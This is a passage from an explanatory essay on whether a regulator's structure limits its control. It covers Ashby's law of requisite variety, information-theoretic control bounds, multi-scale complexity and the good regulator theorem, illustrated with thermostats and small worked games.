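# Whether a regulator's own cognitive structure limits what it can control in complex systems

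## What a regulator is, and three ways its structure might limit it

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in systems of every kind, including machines, animals, companies and governments. The name comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, "steersman". Cyberneticians mostly ignore what a system is made of and ask how it works, so they can describe a circuit, a brain and an office with the same few concepts. In *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) call the field's account of purpose probably its most important innovation. On that account, a system has a goal if it actively resists being pushed away from a preferred state.

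A regulator, or controller, is a system that acts to keep some outcome within a wanted range despite disturbances. A disturbance is any change that would push the outcome out of that range if the regulator did nothing. According to one line of thought in cybernetics, a regulator's own make-up limits what it can control. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version, crediting the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster with the idea that the regulator's "cognitive structure" shapes what it can perceive, and therefore what it can control. This idea can mean at least three things, all of which can be illustrated with a household thermostat.

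### A thermostat, part by part

Suppose a thermostat with a set-point of 20 °C controls the heater in a room. The set-point is the goal, and the room's temperature is the outcome. Cold nights, draughts and open windows are disturbances. A sensor measures the temperature. The thermostat has one rule, which is to run the heater when the reading is below 20 °C and leave it off otherwise. Running the heater is the action. The heater replaces some or all of the heat lost to draughts, the temperature changes, and the sensor takes a new reading.

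That circle, in which the result of one action becomes an input to the next, is called feedback. Wang and colleagues give a simple formula for it, u = K(r − y), where u is the correction, K is a constant called the gain, r is the wanted value, and y is the measured outcome. Under this formula, a room three degrees too cold gets three times the correction of a room one degree too cold. The thermostat is cruder because its heater is either on or off, but its correction also opposes the error, which makes the feedback negative. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that it heated a warm room and let a cold one cool, the feedback would be positive, and each error would lead to a larger one.

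Feedback always acts late because, as Heylighen and Joslyn point out, an error has to appear before the regulator can respond to it. A sensitive thermostat can still keep the error small by reacting to a tenth of a degree. With an outdoor sensor, it could respond to a cold spell before the room cools (feedforward), but it might add heat the room doesn't need if someone has just switched on the oven. The walls also reduce temperature swings without any action by the regulator (buffering).

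The loop is symmetric on paper, so one could describe the outdoors as a regulator that pulls the room towards the outdoor temperature, with the thermostat's set-point as the disturbance. Heylighen and Joslyn reply that control in the ordinary sense needs an asymmetric loop, in which a sensor signal carrying almost no energy releases a great deal of energy from the heater. Without the fuel or the walls, there is no control. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a 1996 entry by Valentin Turchin and three colleagues, describes another asymmetry. A controller can change the controlled system in any way its actions allow, while the controlled system acts on the controller only by changing the controller's representation of it. In the thermostat, that representation is the reading, so anything that happens in the room without changing the reading has no effect on what the thermostat does.

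### Variety and the observer

Regulation reduces variety, which Ashby (1956) defined in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as the number of distinguishable elements in a set, or the logarithm of that number. In one of the book's exercises, someone reads two thermometers on seven occasions, to the nearest degree. The room shows 65, 62, 68, 63, 62, 59 and 61, and a water-bath with a thermostat shows 97, 97, 98, 97, 97, 97 and 97. The room's readings have a variety of six, or about 2.6 bits using logarithms to base 2. The bath's readings have a variety of two, or 1 bit, because its regulator, the thermostat, has kept most of the room's variety out of the water.

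Those counts depend on how precisely the person reads the thermometer. If the same person had read it only to the nearest ten degrees, the bath would have shown a single value and the room just two. Ashby illustrated this with a two-armed semaphore. Each arm can take eight positions, so the pair has 64 combinations. From far away, an observer can't tell which arm is which, so "A up, B down" looks the same as "B up, A down", and the number of distinguishable positions falls to 36 even though the semaphore hasn't changed. Ashby concluded that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that a definite figure may require specifying the observer and what the observer can distinguish.

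Here, an observer is whoever or whatever draws the distinctions that a description of a system relies on, including where the system ends. Ashby imagined a calculator with a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago, an operator either closed a switch or left it open, which magnetised a spot on the tape one way or the other, and that spot now determines whether the machine produces a 1 or a 2. An observer who can see the tape explains the output from the machine's present state, while one who cannot see it has to refer to the switch's earlier position and will insist that the machine has a memory. Ashby denied that the two really conflict, because the first uses "the machine" to mean the calculator, tape and switch, while the second means only the calculator and switch.

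### What "cognitive structure" covers

In a thermostat, "cognitive structure" means only whatever comes between the disturbance and the action. It helps to split this into four parts.

The first limit concerns which differences the thermostat can sense. Its one sensor measures only temperature, so it does not register damp, smoke or the presence of people. The sensor may distinguish hundreds of temperatures, but the thermostat's rule sorts them into only two classes, so a reading of 19.9 and a reading of 5 lead to the same action.

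A regulator is also limited by how much information it can carry. Heylighen and Joslyn define the information in an observation as the uncertainty it removes, I = H(before) − H(after), where the entropy H measures variety, taking probabilities into account. If "too cold" and "warm enough" are equally likely, learning which is true removes one bit. If the room is too cold nine times in ten, the answer removes only about 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually the expected one. A thermostat that took one such reading an hour would pass at most 24 bits a day to the heater, and it would not respond if someone opened and closed a window between readings.

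The rule itself contains a model, in the thin sense that something in the regulator corresponds to the system it regulates. Two possible perceptions and two possible actions allow four rules: always heat, never heat, heat when warm, and heat when cold. Only "heat when cold" regulates the room, and it works because the heater warms the room. If the same thermostat were connected to an air conditioner, the same rule would chill a cold room further. Heylighen and Joslyn call a rule of this kind the system's "knowledge" and work through a slightly larger case, a water creature that must stay at the right depth to keep its temperature. Its three perceptions (too hot, too cold, just right) and three actions (up, down, stay) allow 27 rules. Three of them keep the creature alive, and one of those three wastes no energy. Heylighen and Joslyn also describe a richer kind of model, which the thermostat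 lacks, that lets a regulator predict the result of an action without performing it.

Finally, the thermostat has no access to its own workings. Suppose the sensor sticks at 17 when the target is 20. The heater stays on as the room reaches 25, then 30, even though every part except the sensor is working correctly. A smaller fault is harder to notice. If the sensor reads three degrees low, the thermostat will hold the room at about 23 while its readings stay around the target of 20. A person with a second thermometer could easily find the fault, but the thermostat can't, because it gets the same reading from a working sensor in a room at 20 as from the faulty sensor in a room at 23.

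### Three readings of the claim

On the *capacity* reading, a regulator's structure limits how well it can perform once the disturbances and acceptable outcomes are specified. For example, a thermostat that reads the temperature every hour will let a draughty room's temperature swing further than one that reads it every minute. Two well-known capacity claims are Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a regulator's range of responses limits how far it can reduce the range of outcomes, and the good regulator theorem, which ties good regulation to having a model. Such claims can be stated as theorems whose conditions a reader can check.

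On the *constructivist* reading, structure determines what counts as a system or a problem at all. Constructivism is the philosophy that models are active constructions by the system that has them, rather than passive reflections of reality. A person in a room can tell an open window from a cold night, but a thermostat registers both as a reading below 20. Damp air is not a problem relative to the thermostat, because nothing in the device varies with it. Heylighen and Joslyn endorse a version of constructivism in which a cybernetic system perceives only what points to potential disturbances of its own goals, and the outside world influences its model only by showing which predictions fail. The dispute with the capacity reading is over who lists the disturbances. Somebody has to list them before saying that a regulator has too little variety for them, and a constructivist will point out that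 this person is also an observer, with purposes and a limited stock of distinctions.

On the *self-monitoring* reading, some failures lie in the regulator and can be found only by watching it. The stuck sensor is the simplest case. Wang and colleagues make this claim about AI agents, which are language models that choose actions, use tools and read the results in a loop. An agent may repeat the same action for many steps in a row. Its confidence may have long been out of line with its results, or its reasoning may have drifted from the task. Wang and colleagues hold that no feedback from the environment can correct such failures, because they originate in the process of regulation rather than in the thing regulated.

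A regulator can pass on one reading and fail on another. A thermostat with a powerful heater, a quick sensor and the right rule has enough capacity to control its room's temperature, but it will still overheat the room if the sensor starts to read low. Adding a circuit that tests the sensor every hour fixes that fault, but the thermostat still cannot detect humidity. The three readings also require different evidence. Proofs and measurements bear directly on the capacity reading. The self-monitoring reading depends largely on whether a fault leaves any trace in the signals the regulator already receives. It is harder to say what measurement could settle the constructivist reading, since every measurement already relies on somebody's distinctions.

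### A short chronology

The vocabulary dates from the 1940s. *Second-order Cybernetics* (Scott, 2004) traces much of it to a series of conferences that the Josiah Macy Foundation convened on "circular causal and feedback mechanisms". Engineers, neurologists, anthropologists and economists had been building similar models under different names. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, and the conferences adopted his title. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, included the law of requisite variety in his 1956 textbook. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper whose title states its thesis, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

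By then some cyberneticians had begun to turn their attention to the observer. In 1967 the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had attended the Macy conferences, proposed that the American Society for Cybernetics apply its own ideas to how it was organised. Von Foerster printed her address the following year and titled it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". In 1974 he drew the lasting distinction between first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, which studies observing systems. Heylighen and Joslyn warn against reading this as a clean break. Ashby and other founders had already accepted that models depend on the modeller, as the semaphore example from 1956 shows, and the leaders of the second-order movement had worked on first-order cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s.

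Cybernetics never became established as a separate discipline. In 2001, Heylighen and Joslyn attributed this mainly to the growth of its offshoots, including control engineering, computer science and artificial intelligence, which had drawn away enthusiasm, funding and people. The claim about the regulator's cognitive structure has now returned through artificial intelligence. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed six cybernetic laws as a foundation for designing AI agents. Under the heading of second-order cybernetics, they define a regulator that changes another regulator's rules. This is second-order *regulation*, which an engineer can build without taking a view on von Foerster's question of where the observer stands.

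## What a regulator cannot tell apart or transmit

The capacity reading has an exact form, which Ashby reached through a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). D picks a row in a table of outcomes, R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. The table holds whatever the regulator has to take for granted, such as how much a heater warms a room on a cold night.

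One of Ashby's tables has five rows and four columns, with at least one *a* in every row, so R can get an *a* whatever D does. R can't always get a *b*, because some rows have none, and can never get a *c*. To reach a general result, Ashby excluded tables in which a column contains the same outcome twice. In the remaining tables, if R stays in one column, every change of row changes the outcome, so R can hold the outcome steady only by changing column whenever D changes row.

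Suppose such a table has nine rows and three columns. Any one outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can cover at most three rows. Covering all nine rows therefore takes at least three different outcomes, however well R plays. With r rows and c columns, the minimum is r/c. If V stands for variety measured as a logarithm and O for the outcome, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

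Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator with two responses can at best halve the variety of outcomes, and one with three can at best cut it to a third.

Ashby insisted that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns the ways a rectangular table can be filled in, and he compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three can't. No new circuit or material will violate it, but an engineer can still misapply it by listing the wrong disturbances or misjudging what a response does.

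### From counting to bits

Counting gives a disturbance that strikes once a century the same weight as one that strikes every day. Entropy avoids this. Write H(O|R) for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who knows the response. Write I(D;R), the mutual information, for the number of bits by which knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance. If each fixed response sends different disturbances to different outcomes, then

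H(O) ≥ H(O|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

The inequality holds because learning the response can't, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. The first equality uses the condition on the table. For a fixed response, each disturbance produces a different outcome, so the uncertainty about the disturbance equals the uncertainty about the outcome. The last step follows from the definition of mutual information.

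The regulator chooses its response from a sensor reading, and processing can't add information about the disturbance that the reading lacks. The mutual information between disturbance and response, I(D;R), therefore can't exceed the information the reading carries about the disturbance. It also can't exceed H(R), the entropy of the responses. A poor sensor and a short list of responses limit performance in the same way, and the lower of the two limits applies.

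Ashby's own entropy proof ends in the bound H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R), which is the same quantity in different notation. The middle term is the variety in the response that the disturbance doesn't explain, and it raises the minimum variety left in the outcome. A thermostat that switched its heater on and off at random would have plenty of variety in its actions but wouldn't reduce the variety in the room's temperature. Ashby's best-known phrase for the law, "variety can destroy variety", is true only of variety that depends on the disturbance.

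### Six disturbances

In a small example, each round brings a disturbance d, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. The regulator responds with a number r, and the outcome is (d + r) mod 6, the remainder after dividing d + r by 6. This works like a clock with six hours, where the disturbance moves the hand forward d hours and the regulator moves it forward r more. The goal is to finish at 0. The disturbance has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

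A regulator that reads d exactly and has all six responses can always bring the outcome to 0. With a coarser sensor that merges neighbours, it gets one reading for 0 and 1, another for 2 and 3, and a third for 4 and 5. Its best rule is to respond to these readings with 0, 4 and 2 respectively, which makes the outcome 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The reading carries 1.58 bits, one fewer than d, and that one bit of uncertainty remains in the outcome. No other rule does better, because both values in a pair get the same response, and no single response can bring both to 0.

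With its full sensor restored but only three responses allowed (0, 2 and 4), the regulator does just as badly. Each response brings exactly one disturbance to 0, so the regulator can counter only three of the six, even though it can tell them all apart.

If outcomes 0 and 1 both count as success, the regulator with the coarse sensor never fails, even though its parts and rule are unchanged.

| Sensor | Responses | Information used, I(D;R) | Outcomes that occur | Success if only 0 counts | Success if 0 or 1 counts |
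|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all six | All six | 2.58 bits | 0 | Always | Always |
| Merges neighbours (0 with 1, and so on) | 0, 2, 4 | 1.58 bits | 0, 1 | Half the time | Always |
| Reads all six | 0, 2, 4 | 1.58 bits | 0, 1 | Half the time | Always |
| Merges opposites (0 with 3, and so on) | 0, 4, 5 | 1.58 bits | 0, 3 | Half the time | Half the time |
| None | 0 only | 0 bits | All six | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |

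The sensor that merges opposites carries as much information as the one that merges neighbours, but it still fails half the time under the looser goal. The disturbances it merges end up three hours apart, so at most one of them can be acceptable. Successful regulation therefore depends on which disturbances the sensor distinguishes, as well as on how many bits it carries.

A steady outcome can also be a bad one. With a full sensor and the wrong rule, the regulator could finish at 3 in every round. The outcome would have zero entropy, but the regulator would never succeed, like the faulty thermostat that holds a room at 23 when the target is 20. The law limits how far a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes, but which outcomes remain depends on the rule.

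### How much variety a goal requires

A regulator needs less information about the disturbance when more outcomes are acceptable. If m outcomes are acceptable and the regulator always succeeds, the outcome's entropy is at most log₂ m, so I(D;R) must be at least H(D) − log₂ m. In the six-disturbance game, this minimum is 2.58 bits for one acceptable outcome and 1.58 bits for two. If outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are all acceptable, the minimum is 1 bit, and a sensor that only separates disturbances 0–2 from 3–5 is enough.

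One of Ashby's exercises has the same structure. A butler is expecting one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A will accept sherry or wine, Mrs. B will accept brandy or gin, and Mr. C will accept sherry, brandy or red wine. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them using only two of these drinks. Gin suits Mrs. B and sherry suits both men, so he doesn't need to know which man has arrived.

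A regulator is commonly said to need at least as much variety as the system it regulates. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives this as one of two versions of the law, both credited to Umpleby. The other, that the information available limits the amount of appropriate selection, agrees with the entropy derivation. The common version is too strong as a general rule, since the regulator with three readings and three responses handles all six disturbances once the goal allows two outcomes. It does hold where success means blocking a disturbance completely, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* assumes when it requires one counteraction per disturbance. Anyone applying the law to a real design, as Wang and colleagues do for AI agents, first has to decide which outcomes the goal allows.

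The slogan becomes true if we change what counts as the environment. In *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) count two environmental states as different only if they require different responses. Under that definition, the system must have at least as much variety as its environment. But the environment's variety then depends on the goal, so nobody can measure it by studying the environment alone. There can also be more than one way to group the states. In the six-disturbance game, when outcomes 0 and 1 are both acceptable, disturbance 1 can share a response with disturbance 0 or disturbance 2, but those two can't share one with each other, so somebody has to choose which of them to group with disturbance 1.

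Some disturbances need no response. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing, with an unarmoured fencer, who must watch for and parry each thrust. To cover cases like the shell, he relaxed the condition on the table so that each outcome could appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the bound by log k. Principia Cybernetica Web writes the result as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where E is the essential variable that the regulator protects and K is the variety that buffering removes.

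*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) goes further and argues that Ashby's law overlooks differences in scale. A large structure can deflect fine-scale impacts, such as raindrops, without responding to each one, but it must respond to large-scale impacts to survive. The criticism is fair to the law's simplest form, but Ashby partly anticipated it with his extra term, which allows for passive blocking. However, that term is only a number, so it doesn't specify which disturbances a shell will stop.

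Tolerance and buffering both bear on Ashby's remark that variety depends on the observer's powers of discrimination, which he illustrated with the distant semaphore. An inspector who checks the six-hour clock with a gauge that can't separate 0 from 1, 2 from 3, or 4 from 5 will record the coarse regulator's outcome as constant. The law still holds, because each recorded outcome now appears twice in every column. Ashby's extra term is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and the bound is 2.58 − 1.58 − 1 = 0. A second inspector with a finer gauge will record 1 bit of variety in the same outcomes, and both counts are correct.

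Ashby described a machine with five states that falls into one of two separate cycles and stays there. An observer who merges some of the states sees a machine with two states that settles in one of them. Both descriptions are true, as with the calculator and its tape, and Ashby concluded that a very large system has no unique behaviour apart from a given observer. Since nobody can take in all the information about such a system, he advised the observer to look for partial knowledge that is complete within itself and sufficient for the practical purpose. The six-hour clock fits that advice, because a regulator that needs only to finish at 0 or 1 loses nothing by ignoring the difference between neighbours.

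### Bits per second and bits per step

A regulator that works continuously needs a continuing supply of information, so the law sets a limit on rates. Ashby gave the example of a ship whose telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and whose wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, which together make about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough, so he invited the reader to estimate from it an upper limit for the disturbances that gusts, traffic and shoals cause. The estimate covers only the disturbances the crew has to respond to, because the hull handles many small waves by itself.

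How much of the work can a controller do without looking? Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answered this in terms of entropy. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts and C the state of the controller. In open-loop control, the controller acts without observing the system. In closed-loop control, which uses feedback, C depends on X. Touchette and Lloyd proved that the reduction in the system's entropy, ΔH, obeys

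ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without observation. Each bit that the controller gathers is worth at most one extra bit of order in the system.

Their simplest case is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, neither action reduces the uncertainty, and choosing between them at random doesn't help. A controller that knows the state can flip it whenever it is 1, so the system always ends at 0 and loses one bit of entropy. If the controller also had a reset action that sends both states to 0, it could achieve the same result without knowing the state. ΔH(open) thus plays a role similar to buffering in Ashby's version. It is zero when no action sends two different states to the same state.

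The theorem's open-loop term is the largest entropy reduction possible without observation, taken over all possible starting distributions. An example shows why the actual starting distribution isn't enough. Take four equally likely states, 0 to 3, and two actions. Action A sends 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 where they are. Action B sends 2 and 3 to 0, and moves 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. Without observation, either action cuts the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that has one bit of information, telling it which half the state is in, can always pick the action that ends at 0, and so removes all 2 bits. That is more than the 0.5 bits removed without observation plus the 1 bit of information. The theorem still holds because action A removes a whole bit if the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which raises the limit to 2 bits. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the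 study of control systems*, explains that the initial distribution alone is not enough because a feedback controller's observation has already changed the distribution by the time it acts.

The bound applies more narrowly than its name suggests. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states it for a single closed-loop action and treats repeated actions separately. Entropy also doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, and Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy necessary but not sufficient for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to the more general class of convex costs.

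A controller needs new information at every step if the system amplifies small errors. Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to the logistic map, x(next) = rx(1 − x), a standard example of chaos, under a control method that adjusts r slightly whenever x comes near a target. For every permitted value of r, the map still stretches small intervals by an average factor of 2^λ per step, where λ depends on r. Without observation, uncertainty about x grows by at least the smallest such λ, in bits, at each step, so the controller must receive at least that many bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

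The same arithmetic is easier to follow for a quantity that simply grows fourfold each step:

x(next) = 4x + u + w

Here u is the controller's correction and w is a disturbance that the controller can't foresee, which lies somewhere in an interval of width W. Suppose the controller knows that x lies in an interval of width L, and then receives a message of b bits. The message can divide the interval into 2^b equal parts and identify the right one. Growth stretches that part fourfold. The correction slides it along without making it any narrower, and the disturbance adds its own width. The new width is therefore

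L(next) = 4L/2^b + W

With one bit a step, the old uncertainty doubles. With two bits, stretching and dividing cancel exactly, but every step adds another W, so the total grows without limit. With three bits, the old uncertainty halves each step and the width settles at 2W. Keeping x within bounds therefore takes more than 2 bits a step on average, and alternating between two and three bits would work.

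The general result for linear systems is the data-rate theorem, which Tatikonda and Mitter, and separately Nair and Evans, established in the early 2000s. A controller that receives its information over an error-free channel can keep the system bounded only if the channel's rate exceeds the sum of log₂ of the growth factors for all directions in which the system grows. If one quantity grows fourfold each step, another doubles and a third halves, the controller needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step, because the shrinking quantity adds nothing to the sum.

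Neither a stronger motor nor a better algorithm changes that sum. In that sense the limit is real, but it applies only to keeping an unstable system bounded. A room's temperature drifts towards the temperature outdoors and stops, so the theorem requires no information to keep it bounded. Keeping the room near 20 °C is a stricter goal, for which the thermostat's readings matter.

### Memory, probing and better instruments

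A regulator can sometimes make up for a coarse sensor by taking several readings. In one version of the six-hour game, the disturbance stays the same for several rounds, and the neighbour-merging sensor reads the outcome instead of the disturbance. In the first round, the regulator responds with 0, and the sensor shows that the hand is at 0 or 1. In the second round, the regulator responds with 1, which puts the hand at 1 or 2, and the sensor can tell those apart. From the third round on, the regulator knows the disturbance and always finishes at 0. To do this, it has to remember the first reading and choose its second response partly to gain information.

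Ashby's exercises include a card trick that works the same way. A conjurer shows 21 cards to a bystander, who silently chooses one. The conjurer deals the cards into three heaps, asks which heap holds the chosen card, and repeats this twice. Each answer distinguishes three possibilities, so three answers can distinguish 27, which is enough for 21 cards. A full pack of 52 would need a fourth deal.

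The trick works only if the bystander sticks to one card. If a new and unrelated disturbance arrives every round, old readings carry no information about it, so memory doesn't help. The derivation also covers regulators with memory if the whole record of readings replaces the latest one. I(D;R) still can't exceed the information that record carries about the present disturbance. The controller in the fourfold-growth example remembers everything it has received and still needs more than 2 bits a step. Memory helps most when disturbances persist or follow a pattern, though whether a regulator that exploits the pattern must contain a model of it is a separate question.

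A better instrument overcomes the limit more directly, but only if the instrument was the cause of it. Ashby imagined a general who faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. That is 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's ten million. More signallers would help up to a point, but the general can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so even perfect intelligence wouldn't allow complete regulation. Few generals need complete regulation, though, since one who only has to hold a bridge can ignore most of what the ten divisions do.

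Extra observers help when they notice different things. In another exercise, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but can't tell their sex, while his wife can tell the sex but knows nothing about breeds. Together they can sort chicks into 16 classes, because his 3 bits and her 1 bit add up to 4. Two farmers who both knew only the breeds would still have 3 bits.

This also limits what a second regulator can achieve by watching the first. If the second regulator receives only the first one's coarse readings, it can't separate disturbances that those readings merge. It might still improve control by correcting a bad rule, or by adjusting the sensor so that it merges neighbours instead of opposites. In the six-hour game with two acceptable outcomes, that adjustment raises the success rate from 50% to 100% without any extra bits. A second regulator with its own sensor can also add information.

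### Delegation and the multi-scale law

Ashby applied the law to dictators. He argued that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said his control was total. Ashby admitted that only the future could test this claim, and said its chief virtue for now was that it was exact and uncompromising.

His own account of control suggests a more favourable case for the person at the top. Suppose a controller chooses targets and a separate regulator meets them despite disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome without observing any disturbance. In one exercise, the controller wants to determine the outcome at 20 bits a second, and disturbances arrive at 5 bits a second, of which only 2 would get through if the regulator did nothing. The regulator must receive at least 20 bits a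 second of instructions from the controller and 2 bits a second about the disturbances, and its actions must carry 22. Delegation frees the controller from dealing with disturbances, but it doesn't increase the number of separate decisions one person can make in a day.

Ashby wrote in 1958 that a team of n people, if efficiently organised, might have a limit perhaps n times as high as one person's. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's multi-scale law expresses part of that proviso mathematically. They divide a system into components and specify what each must distinguish. If y₁ represents the conditions that require different responses from the first component, x₁, then the state of x₁ must determine y₁, so that H(y₁|x₁) = 0. The same applies to every other component. A system can therefore have a distinct state for every state of the environment and still not meet the requirement, because the distinctions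 may be in the wrong components.

Suppose two rooms each need heating half the time, independently of each other. One switch that controls both heaters can't meet their needs, because it has 1 bit of variety and the rooms have 2, which violates Ashby's ordinary law. Now suppose the rooms always need heat at the same time, but each has its own thermostat, and the two thermostats switch on and off independently. The thermostats have 2 bits of variety and the rooms only 1, so the ordinary law is satisfied. The thermostats will still fail, because half the time one is on while the other is off, even though both rooms need the same thing.

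To detect this second kind of failure, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam measure complexity at each scale. They start with the whole system and divide it into parts, one cut at a time. Complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the whole. Complexity at scale n is the information shared between the two pieces separated by the cut that creates the nth part. Two independent thermostats have 2 bits of complexity at scale 1 and 0 at scale 2, while the two rooms that need heat together have 1 bit at each scale. Under the multi-scale law, a system can match its environment only if it has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, so the independent thermostats fail at scale 2. The proof uses the fact that if each piece of the system determines the state of its own piece of the environment, the system's pieces must share at least as much information as the environment's pieces do.

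However, the formalism describes correlations, not causes, so it cannot show whether two regulators are connected. Two unconnected thermostats, each sensing its own room, will still switch on together whenever the rooms get cold together.

A second theorem, the sum rule, states that complexity added up over all scales equals the sum of the components' separate entropies. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate it with a hierarchy of seven people, a leader with two subordinates who each have two subordinates of their own. Each person's behaviour has complexity 3c. If everyone copies the leader exactly, the group has complexity 3c at every scale from 1 to 7, which adds up to 21c. If all seven act independently, the group has complexity 21c at scale 1 and none at larger scales. Giving the lower ranks some autonomy produces a distribution between these two. With the same people, each behaving with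 the same complexity, the group can gain variety in small matters only by giving up coordination in large ones. More people, or more capable ones, would raise the total.

Whether central or local control works better depends on the disturbances. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that a purely national education policy will fail towns with different needs, while it would be ineffective for each city to set its own international trade policy. A profile can prove that an arrangement is bound to fail but not that it will work, because components with enough variety may still choose the wrong responses. There is no single correct profile, because a system can be divided into parts in many ways. The law holds for every division, as long as the system and its environment are divided in the same way, so a mismatch under any one division rules the arrangement out.

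## Whether a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates

In the six-hour clock game, a regulator that sees every disturbance succeeds by responding to 1 with 5, to 2 with 4, and so on. Someone who saw only its responses could work out the disturbances. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that good regulation always involves a correspondence of this kind, which makes the regulator a model of what it regulates. If they were right, a poor model would limit control just as a poor sensor does. Later theorems support narrower versions of the claim, using different definitions of a model.

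### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system S, a regulator R and a set of outcomes Z. At an airport, the events in S might be the positions of aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, while the events in R take place in the control tower. Each combination of system event and response has a fixed outcome. The system's events occur with fixed probabilities, and the conditional probabilities p(R|S) describe how often the regulator gives each response to each event. The regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) would give the outcomes a lower entropy, H(Z).

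The proof starts with an optimal regulator that sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, r₁ and r₂. Suppose these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂, and z₁ is at least as common as z₂ overall. Using r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less would make the outcomes more uneven, which lowers their entropy. For example, two outcomes that occur 60% and 40% of the time have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while a 70–30 split has 0.88. But under an optimal regulator, the entropy of the outcomes is already as low as possible, so r₁ and r₂ must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can then drop one of them without changing the outcome. Doing this for every event leaves exactly one response to each, so the regulator's responses are a function of the system's events, h: S → R. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping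 h".

Suppose a room has two identical heaters and the weather is either mild or cold. The room stays at 20 °C if both heaters are off in mild weather and exactly one is on in cold weather. When it is cold, one regulator always turns on the left heater, while another tosses a coin to choose a heater. Both keep the room at 20 °C, so both are optimal, but only the first regulator's response is a function of the weather. The second is therefore a good regulator that isn't a model in the theorem's sense.

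Conant and Ashby knew about such cases, and wrote that the optimal regulators that aren't models are all "unnecessarily complex". That describes the coin-tosser fairly, but it means the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, while their paper's title claims the result for every good one. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) credits blog posts by John Baez in 2016 and John Wentworth in 2021 with pointing out this gap.

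Another problem is that the theorem requires very little of the function h. If the room is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the best regulator leaves both heaters off, and h assigns the same response to mild and cold weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that even a constant rule like this counts as a model under the theorem. At the other extreme, h could be a lookup table with a different response for every event. Neither rule would let the regulator predict what would happen if it acted differently, which is the purpose of the richer models that Heylighen and Joslyn describe.

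Conant and Ashby themselves struggled to define "model". They compared a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a map of Switzerland that exaggerates the mountains, and a subway map that shows only the connections, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They conceded that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any claim like their title true.

The theorem can still help a designer by narrowing the search to functions from events to responses. With two kinds of weather and three responses (off, left, right), there are 3² = 9 such functions. But the theorem doesn't establish a limit on control, because it describes only optimal regulators and doesn't show how badly a regulator without a model would do. The proof also adjusts the response to each event separately, so it assumes that the regulator can tell all the events apart. "Optimal" here means only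 that the outcome is steady, even if it is bad.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought it better to respond to the causes of errors than to the errors themselves. In their example, if a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, so its brain temperature rises without falling first. They called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation in the outcome.

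Control theorists reached almost the opposite conclusion about a different problem, in which the disturbance follows a known pattern but the engineer doesn't know the controlled system exactly. Their result is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. A room with a constant draught shows how it works. Let y be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, so that a negative y means it is too cold. Each hour, half of the deviation fades, the draught removes 3 degrees, and the heater adds u:

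y(next) = 0.5y + u − 3

Without heating, the room settles 6 degrees below its target. A proportional controller, u = −Ky, heats the room in proportion to the error. With K = 1, the room settles 2 degrees too cold, because the heater runs only while there is an error. A larger K reduces the error, but once K reaches 1.5, the controller overcorrects so strongly that the temperature never settles. Whenever the room does settle, it is therefore more than 1.5 degrees too cold.

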